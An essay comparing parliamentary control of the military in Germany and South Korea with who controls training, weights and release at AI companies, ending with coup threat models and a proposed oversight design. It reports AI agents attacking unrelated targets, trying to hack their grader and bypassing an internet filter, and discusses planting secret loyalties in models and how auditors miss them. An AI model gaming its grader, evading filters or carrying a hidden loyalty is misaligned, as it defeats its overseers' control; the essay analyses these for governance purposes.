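The Federal Constitutional Court inferred on 12 July 1994 that the Bundestag must approve missions abroad, though the Basic Law doesn't expressly require it. The government had put German crews on NATO radar aircraft over Bosnia and sent ships to the Adriatic and troops to Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats sued, and so did the Free Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition. The judges allowed Germany to join such missions through the United Nations or NATO, but they held that the government should have asked the Bundestag first. They based the approval requirement on the constitution's other military provisions and on a German tradition of parliamentary control going back to 1918.

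The Bundestag can refuse a mission but cannot order one, and the government decides how to carry out approved missions. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that European integration cannot remove the need for the Bundestag's consent.

The Bundestag (2005) turned the ruling into a statute, the Parliamentary Participation Act. The act requires the Bundestag's consent for any mission abroad in which armed soldiers are involved in fighting or can expect to be. Planning and preparation don't need consent, nor does humanitarian aid where soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence. The government's request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so members who want a smaller mission have to persuade the government before it submits the request.

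The mandate for Aspides, the European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea, is typical. It lets up to 350 German soldiers protect merchant ships from Yemen's Houthi militia until the end of October 2027, at an extra cost of about €18.9 million. They may enter a country's territorial waters only if that country agrees, according to the Bundestag's *Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer um ein Jahr verlängert* (2026). Members first debated the extension on 8 October 2026 and had approved it by 15 October, when the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk reported the vote in *Bundeswehr-Einsätze im Roten Meer und Südsudan verlängert* (2026).

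Small missions of plainly minor importance, such as reconnaissance parties, can be approved faster. The government circulates its request, and the mission counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days.

### Emergencies and recall

The German government may act before a vote if there is no time to wait, or if a public debate would endanger the people soldiers are trying to rescue. It must still inform the Bundestag, request consent without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. In August 2021, German troops began flying people out of Kabul after the Taliban took the city. The Bundestag approved the operation on 25 August, a day before the last German evacuation flights left.

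Some missions end before the Bundestag can vote on them. In February 2011, armed German soldiers flew 132 people out of Libya without the government ever asking for the Bundestag's consent. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government did not have to seek a vote once the rescue was over, but did have to inform the Bundestag. This rule is sensible for an evacuation but would be a poor one for an air strike, which can also be over within hours.

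Section 8 of the Act lets the Bundestag withdraw its consent at any time and sets no conditions for doing so. The Bundestag is not known to have used this power, or to have refused a government's request outright. A chancellor normally has a majority, and its members rarely want to humiliate their own government over troops already in the field. They can still make consent hard to obtain. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder had to combine the vote on joining the American campaign after the 11 September attacks with a vote of confidence in himself, and he won with two more votes than he needed.

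### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2026 about 140 German soldiers were sailing toward the Strait of Hormuz to help clear mines off Iran. ntv's *Deutsche Marine ist für möglichen Hormus-Einsatz im Roten Meer* (2026) reported that they had already passed through the Suez Canal, although the Bundestag had not approved the mission. The Act allowed the voyage as preparation. Four days later, dpa-AFX's *Regierung dämpft Erwartung an Hormus-Mandat vor Sommerpause* (2026) reported that the government was playing down hopes of a vote before the summer recess.

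*Die Bundeswehr demonstriert wieder ihre parlamentarische Lähmung*, an opinion article in the political magazine Cicero, called for a fundamental reform of the consent rule. It argued that clearing mines is a narrow task, and that the 1994 ruling never required every small support mission to go through the same procedure as a combat mission. But it also reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted an end to the fighting first and a mandate under international law. If those were his conditions, the Bundestag was not the main cause of delay. The Aspides extension took about a week, though approving a new mission near a war would probably take longer.

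The consent rule could matter more if an ally is attacked. Von Rochow (2026), in *Die Reichweite der europäischen Beistandspflicht*, asks what happens if Germany owes an EU partner assistance and the Bundestag refuses. The Constitutional Court has not decided how the consent rule works in that situation. NATO's treaty leaves each member to take the action "it deems necessary", which gives the Bundestag some discretion. The EU's assistance clause is stricter because it calls for aid by all the means in a member's power. The government could use the emergency exception for the first days, but it would then have to seek consent after its soldiers had already gone to war.

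A commission under a former defence minister, Volker Rühe, proposed modest changes to the Act in 2015, but the Bundestag never passed them. The main military bill before the Bundestag in autumn 2026 deals with raising forces. According to the Bundestag's *Überwiegend Zustimmung zum geplanten Reservestärkungsgesetz* (2026), the government wants the power to compel reservists to do limited peacetime service beyond exercises. Sending them on an armed mission abroad would still need a Bundestag vote.

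### German soldiers at home

Within Germany, the armed forces may do only what the Basic Law expressly permits, apart from defending the country. Article 35 lets them help after a natural disaster or a very serious accident. Article 87a lets them help the police against organised, armed insurgents, but only if the police cannot cope and the insurgents threaten the democratic order or the state's existence.

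Germany's federal government can order the armed forces to act against insurgents at home without a prior vote, but it must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. In a disaster that affects several states, the Bundesrat alone can end the military's help. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that only the whole cabinet, and not the defence minister who commands the troops, can deploy the forces in such a disaster, even when time is short.

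### South Korea's two chains

South Korea's president commands the armed forces, but the Armed Forces Organization Act divides responsibilities below the president much as American law does. Unlike his American counterpart, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has operational command of combat units. The chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force recruit, train and supply those units. The defence minister supervises both the chairman and the service chiefs.

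Martial law disrupts this arrangement. On the defence minister's recommendation, the president appoints a general as martial law commander, who takes over much of the civil administration. Many officers expected the job to go to the chairman, whose staff kept the martial law plans. President Yoon Suk Yeol instead gave it to the Army chief, General Park An-su, who had no operational command in normal times.

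### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon was a conservative facing an Assembly that his liberal opponents controlled. Testimony and court findings give roughly this sequence:

| Time | What happened | On whose orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 p.m. | Ministers meet for about five minutes | Yoon |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television | Yoon |
| About 10:30 p.m. | Intelligence troops enter the election commission's offices; the defence minister warns commanders that he will punish disobedience | Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun |
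| 11 p.m. | A decree banning all political activity takes effect | Park, in whose name it was issued |
| 11:37 p.m. | Police close the Assembly's gates again after briefly letting members in | The national police chief, after a call from Park |
| 11:48 p.m. | The first helicopters bring special forces to the Assembly | The special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-keun, on the minister's orders |
| 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building | Kwak, through the unit's colonel |
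| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law | The National Assembly |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet agrees | Yoon |

The Capital Defense Command also sent troops to the Assembly. The Defense Counterintelligence Command reported directly to the minister. Kim Yong-hyun told its officers to arrest 14 politicians, including the Assembly's speaker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

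Kwak testified that Yoon phoned him after midnight and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The Constitutional Court believed Kwak over Kim Yong-hyun, who claimed the order had been to bring out "agents", a word that sounds like "lawmakers" in Korean.

### What stopped it

The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members, or 151 of 300, asks him to. The 190 who voted included 18 from Yoon's own party. Kwak began withdrawing his troops soon after the vote, which suggests that it influenced officers who were already uneasy. It had less effect on Yoon, who waited more than three hours to comply. Prosecutors say he told the head of the Capital Defense Command to carry on, saying he could declare martial law two or three more times.

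The members could hold the vote only because the soldiers had not reached the chamber. An officer at the Capital Defense Command refused for about 40 minutes to clear the helicopters through restricted airspace because nobody would tell him their purpose. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, told troops on their way to the Assembly not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Members' aides piled furniture against the doors. Lawyers at the Counterintelligence Command objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers, and teams sent to take them waited nearby. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

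The split between the two chains of command did much less to stop martial law. Kim Yong-hyun had authority over both and telephoned the commanders he wanted, so the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had no chance to refuse. Choosing Park, the Army chief, may even have hindered the plan. Park said he had learned of martial law from Yoon's speech, and his headquarters was more than 100 kilometres south of Seoul. About 30 of his staff officers set off by bus around 3 a.m., two hours after the Assembly's vote, and soon turned back.

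The soldiers' slowness mattered first, because the vote would not have helped if the arrests had come before it. The vote then gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave. Without it, their reluctance might not have lasted until morning, with more troops arriving and a minister threatening punishment.

### The courts

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. All eight judges agreed on the merits, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. They rejected the idea that martial law was too political for them to judge, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

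On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years. Yoon had argued that he only wanted to show the public how the liberals were paralysing the government, and that he would have respected a vote against him. The arrest list and his call to Kwak make that hard to believe. He has appealed, and prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty. The appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which relays a Korea Herald report. Yoon is also appealing a separate 30-year sentence over military drone operations against Pyongyang in October 2024, according to the same report.

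One of Yoon's convictions became final on 9 July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because he had denied his ministers their right to deliberate before he declared martial law. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 ministers to his office, where several say he just told them his decision. He notified nine others too late or not at all. The cabinet meeting was supposed to act as a check on the president before any soldier moved, but it failed to do so.

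Yoon's office then tried to hide this. Three days after the proclamation, an aide, Kang Eui-gu, drew up a cover document for it and collected signatures from Yoon, the prime minister and the defence minister. The Korea Times' *Appeals court upholds 18-month prison term for ex-presidential aide* (2026) reports that judges thought Kang wanted to make the procedure look legitimate.

Ministers who went along with martial law have also gone to prison. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo received 15 years, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). In October 2026 an appeal court reduced the former justice minister's 25-year sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection. The judges reasoned that, given his legal career, he must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. These sentences give future ministers a strong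 reason to object, or at least not to take part.

### Changes since 2024

In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from keeping members out or entering its grounds without the speaker's approval. The amendment gives legal protection to the Assembly's vote to end martial law. A president willing to send troops into the chamber might ignore it, but an officer given that order can now cite a specific rule for refusing.

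The new president, Lee Jae Myung, appointed Ahn Gyu-back as the first civilian defence minister in 64 years and replaced all the four-star officers. In January 2026 an advisory panel recommended breaking up the Counterintelligence Command and giving its investigations to the military police. That would make it harder for a minister to find one loyal unit that can both watch and arrest politicians. The minister would still head both chains of command, as Kim Yong-hyun did.

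### Consent first or recall afterwards

Germany and South Korea both require legislative consent before most armed missions abroad. In an emergency at home, both let the executive act first but give the legislature power to stop the action.

Germany and South Korea differ in what happens when the legislature cannot vote. Without a Bundestag vote, German soldiers stay at home rather than leave on an ordinary mission abroad, whereas martial law in South Korea continues until the National Assembly votes to end it. Every absent member in effect supports martial law, so a president who expects to lose the vote has a reason to keep members out of the building. Germany's emergency missions abroad also depend on a later vote, but the soldiers on them are too far away to stop the Bundestag from meeting. Germany's rule on using soldiers against insurgents has the same weakness as South Korea's martial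 law rule, although a government would have to prevent votes in two chambers, because either can end the operation.

If martial law required the Assembly's prior consent, legislators would not have to rush to the chamber to vote to lift it. The requirement would be riskiest in South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery and where an attack might leave no time or place for a vote. It also might not have stopped Yoon, who skipped the cabinet deliberation that the law already required. But everyone would have known that the Assembly had not voted, while few soldiers could know what had happened in a five-minute meeting in his office.

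A smaller change would keep the president's power to act first. The president must lift martial law after the Assembly votes to end it, but the constitution sets no deadline. If martial law ended automatically when that vote passed, or within a few hours of its declaration unless the Assembly approved it, soldiers would not have to wait for the president to lift it.

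## Who controls training, weights and release at AI companies

Unlike a German government, which needs parliament's consent to send soldiers into combat, an American company needs no outside consent to train an AI model more capable than any that exists. Its managers decide, usually after hearing from an internal safety group.

Three leading AI companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), publish safety rules for their frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Training such a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run it. After training, employees typically use the model inside the company before customers get it.

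| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
| Anthropic | Company leadership | The board and, in some cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Internal risk staff and outside reviewers |
| Google DeepMind | Leadership and councils inside Google | The board of its parent company, Alphabet | Internal safety teams |

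Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. If they lost confidence in the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could choose directors willing to replace him, but that would be a slow way to stop a training run due to start in a week.

### The decision to train

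Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI may keep training a model with "High" dangerous capabilities but may not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level.

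Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can no longer try to hold it to a promise to do so.

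Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on warning thresholds. When tests show a model nearing a dangerous capability, staff draw up a response plan and councils inside Google review it. The plan may include pausing development or release.

### Custody of the weights

The companies protect weights with something like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists encryption, logging and approval by more than one person. Under Anthropic's plans from 2024, an employee who wanted access would have to use a hardware security device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

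These controls work best against a thief or a careless employee. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its then-current security standard so that its controls no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff with the skill to get around them. It has since tightened its security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

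None of this restrains the company's managers. Both people who approve access work for the same company, and no outside body holds a code needed to run the model. A chief executive who wanted to use a model for something the board had not approved would already have custody of it.

### Use inside the company

The published rules cover internal use of models the least. OpenAI's governance framework covers models OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic reviews models before employees start using them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that review and also covers unreleased models.

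A model can do damage before any customer uses it, so a check at release can come too late. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

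A company can also use each model to help build the next one. In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. This is a good objection because a better method for supervising a model may also make it more capable, and a researcher with a deadline will be tempted to call such work safety research.

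### Release

Before OpenAI releases a model, the Safety Advisory Group reviews what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then OpenAI's leadership decides whether to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved", according to OpenAI (2025). This is the clearest veto at any of the three companies. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business, so its members belong to OpenAI but not to its management.

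At Anthropic, management normally decides whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve when the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

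Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal governance body to accept the safety argument before the company generally releases a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. Alphabet's board could intervene, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes, so they can choose the directors.

Companies also write the tests that their models have to pass. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, and OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. But OpenAI can rewrite its framework, as long as it shows material changes to the board committee and publishes its reasons within 30 days.

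### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

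A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it delayed the start of training for its next model from that month to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, so that its models more reliably act as intended, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

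OpenAI's board committee could have ordered the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra by itself. The committee's published power covers releases, so the training pauses would have needed the full board or management. Anthropic's board could have ordered either a release delay or a training pause, and the Trust could have used its power over directors to put pressure on the board. Nobody outside the two companies had clear legal authority to order any of these pauses, prevent them, or stop the companies from resuming at any time.

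Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a pause took place. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best outside evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. It disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, therefore accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the legal risk only gives the company a reason to describe a delay honestly, and doesn't oblige it to delay.

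### What outsiders can stop

Since September 2026, several outsiders have gained a formal role. Most can inspect or criticise a company, but only the European Commission has direct power over release.

| Outsider | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | See internal systems and publish findings | Stop training, internal use or release |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House accord | Check safeguards and press the company to fix faults | Enforce the accord in court |
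| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | Examine a developer's safety practices from outside | Take over its decision to train or release |
| The European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Stop a company from training a model in California |

Amodei pledged in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic has since given company laptops and office space to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may publicly disclose any removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according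 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrower reviews.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank supervisor's agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR is there only because Anthropic invited it. METR could tell the public that a model is dangerous, which would embarrass the company and perhaps frighten its customers, but Anthropic could continue training.

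President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will set the standards together, and the government does not appoint the auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

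The accord may still change behaviour at a company whose board had paid little attention to safety, because directors who receive a written warning can't later claim ignorance. Presidential findings had a similar effect on covert action, but a statute required them, whereas a company can withdraw from the accord.

Illinois's law at least requires outside audits instead of leaving them to the company's discretion. These audits are only inspections, though, and the company doesn't need the auditor's permission to proceed. An audit might reveal that a company ignored its own safety group, but someone else would have to act on the finding.

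The European Commission's power is much stronger. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power concerns the European market, so a company could comply by not selling the model there and go on using it at home. The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

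The missing power is one to block training or internal use before it starts, which Amodei has now proposed that Congress give to regulators.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, the US government tried to override an AI company's rules in order to loosen them. Anthropic had supplied Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir since late 2024. In July 2025, it signed a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026).

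Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and a model could now assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not set limits on the military that Congress had not set.

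In February Amodei said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on directing industry, to force Anthropic to drop the restrictions. They had also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

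Anthropic refused to comply. At the end of the month, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the department formalized in March. The government did not carry out its threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the act lets a president change a model's rules.

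Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She thought the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its own suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, and together they left other agencies free to use Claude but let the Defense Department keep excluding it from its contracts.

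The department had a serious argument. Wei and Shu describe how a supplier can influence military decisions without commanding anyone, by training a model to refuse certain requests, changing it in an update, or withdrawing it. An officer may not be able to find out why the model refused. Anthropic's managers are unelected, and a commander should not first learn of a company's policy when the model refuses a request during an operation.

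A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys from another supplier. Wei and Shu recommend a similar approach, in which the military can replace one company's model with another's and keeps control of the rules and final approval. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test such a system. The designation went much further than changing suppliers, because it treated a disagreement over contract terms as a security threat. If it stands, other companies will have good reason not to set limits.

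Anthropic signed Trump's accord in September and still claims the right to decide how customers may use Claude. Its usage policy of 12 November extended the ban on weapons work to software, components and the arming of drones. IT之家's *Anthropic 修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待 Claude AI 模型* (2026) reports that the company can adjust its rules for certain government customers if it thinks the contract and safeguards are strict enough.

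## Applying the military divisions to frontier AI

Anthropic and the Defense Department argued over who may limit what a model does. The case for dividing authority over AI starts from a larger worry, that a single chief executive or president could control enough capable AI to take over a country.

### AI that obeys one person

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence and let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

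A head of state could replace soldiers with robots built to obey him. He already commands the forces, so he could ask for this without seeming to plot anything. In a crisis, the military might accept the robots before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to an unlawful order. Davidson said in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that programming robots to obey the head of state might be completely legal under current American law.

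A chief executive could act less openly. Once AI systems did most of his company's research, he could tell one model to train a hidden loyalty to him into the next, which would pass it on to its successors. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty. The models would behave well in tests, and the military might eventually buy drones that run on one of them.

A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself. It might use them to design weapons, plan a political campaign or break into military systems, while its opponents had only much weaker models.

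None of these plots would need most of the armed forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, said on AXRP that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. He thinks 10% of a robot army would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

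The argument assumes AI that is better than top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought judged that AI could not yet help much with a coup. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, "Critical" for cyberattacks, but armies still consist mostly of people.

Secret loyalties are closer to reality. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that people can already train simple ones into models with public weights. Auditors who see only a model's answers can miss these loyalties. The paper also describes a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This behavior is disturbing, but it does not prove that anyone planted it.

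Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He had multiplied two steps of about 40% each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president are separate routes to a coup. The figure is unreliable, but the argument for precautions doesn't depend on a precise one.

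Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, auditing them for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. It acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but hopes that many leaders would try only if they had an easy opportunity, so that removing it would prevent most attempts. This is plausible for a chief executive who never set out to rule a country, but less so for a president who has already decided to stay in office.

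### A president who can check every memo

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could concentrate power without a coup and largely with today's tools. In his view, practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional limits have. One person can't supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an instruction, misread it or never learn what the President wants.

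A president could train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check every memo and recommendation against his likely wishes. This would extend his influence to matters he had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs, and Meta could not refuse because anyone can run Llama.

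This control over officials would strengthen four other powers that Rozenshtein expects AI to expand:

- emergency powers, because AI-assisted attacks could make emergencies almost permanent;
- law enforcement, because software could find every minor violation;
- government messaging, which could reach each voter with a different story;
- secret military systems, which neither Congress nor the courts could inspect or understand.

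Rozenshtein argues that resistance inside the bureaucracy, which supporters of unitary executive theory treat as a defect, may help protect the country from tyranny. The Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to fire officials, and a president could use AI to identify which ones to fire.

One of his own examples complicates the argument. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military AI probes the American electrical grid. Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes, and the President does not learn of it until breakfast. The President, like Congress, has lost control of the decision. Power in such a system belongs to whoever wrote its rules, who could be the President, a general or a contractor. Approval of those standing rules therefore matters more than human approval of the response at 3:50 a.m.

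### Borrowing from the military

Explicit comparisons with the military statutes are rare. In an article for Defense One, John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and Laura Junor called for a Goldwater-Nichols Act for emerging technology. They wanted high rank to require skill with technology, just as the original Act had made it require joint experience, but they did not propose dividing authority over AI.

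Forethought suggests keeping the ordinary chain of command over autonomous weapons, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of them, so that a general could command the weapons only through human subordinates. Alternatively, several people would have to approve an order to a large group of weapons, and a court might be able to veto it. For sharing decisions between countries, Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement, under which American, British and Canadian representatives jointly managed the development of nuclear weapons.

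The table pairs the military divisions with possible AI counterparts. Ideas marked "none" in the last column are new suggestions, and the way the design below combines the parts is also new.

| Military division | AI counterpart | Existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The services prepare forces and combatant commanders use them | The developer trains a model, and a separate authority decides whether anyone may use it | Forethought: different teams for different stages of development; Wei and Shu: the military, not the supplier, approves any action |
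| A civilian commission kept the nuclear bombs | Someone outside the company holds one of two keys to the weights | Forethought: approval by several people; none for an outside keyholder |
| The President signs a finding for covert action and reports it | An official signs for any secret or unrestricted use and reports it to legislators | Forethought: share information on use with legislators from all major parties; none for signed authorisations |
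| Britain's military law expires unless Parliament renews it | A licence to use a model expires unless an authority renews it | Rozenshtein: emergencies that end after 30 or 60 days; none for model licences |
| A former regular officer must wait to become Secretary of Defense | A waiting period between working for a developer and overseeing it, in both directions | None |
| Federal troops may not act as police, with exceptions | No autonomous weapons against the country's own people, and no partisan use of government AI | Forethought |
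| Two officers must act together to launch a missile | One company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut it down | Davidson, on AXRP |

Some of these military divisions need changes before they fit AI. A model used inside its company may help train its successor, whereas an air-defence battery on duty plays no part in building the next one. An authority that approved only public releases would therefore act too late to catch a secret loyalty.

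Custody of a model also differs from custody of a bomb, which can stay in storage until someone needs it. A model is useful only while it is running, so its custodian can't lock the weights away and must instead control how people run and change them.

### A design with four bodies

Imagine that Congress applied these ideas to the most capable models and divided the work among four bodies. The periods given are only illustrative.

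- The developer trains the model. Different teams control the training data, the code and the tests, and more than one person reviews every change to the code.
- A licensing office in the executive branch decides whether the developer may use the model for research and whether it may release it. Each licence lasts six months.
- A non-profit custodian holds one of two keys. People need both to change the approved weights or to run the model without its usual logs and safeguards.
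- An auditor reads the training data, code and logs, and reports to members of both parties in Congress.

The auditor answers to Congress because of a conflict of interest described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. The executive branch has every reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but none to check whether it favours the executive branch. All the institutions that can now evaluate frontier models are part of that branch.

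Congress probably could not let its auditor block a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The auditor therefore has no key and issues no licences, but it can publish findings and warn the other bodies.

The law would also bar autonomous weapons from firing on people inside the country. Any official who wanted to use a model without its safeguards would have to sign an authorisation naming the purpose, and congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours. Anyone moving from the developer to lead one of the other bodies, or back, would have to wait two years.

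### A chief executive wants a hidden loyalty

The chief executive wants the next model to favour him whenever his interests conflict with the government's. He might first ask the company's current model to write the training examples. If it follows the rules Forethought recommends, it refuses, and the request stays in the logs. He could use a copy trained without safeguards, but the custodian holds one of the keys to it. If he asked his engineers instead, he would need people on several teams, and any of them could report him.

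He would still have advantages over an ordinary employee. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 forum post, points out that senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and get around monitoring. They will also be among the last people at the company to be replaced by AI.

If the examples did get into the training data, the licensing office might find nothing, because the model would behave well during the office's tests. The auditor would have a better chance of finding the problem. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. Teams that could read the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

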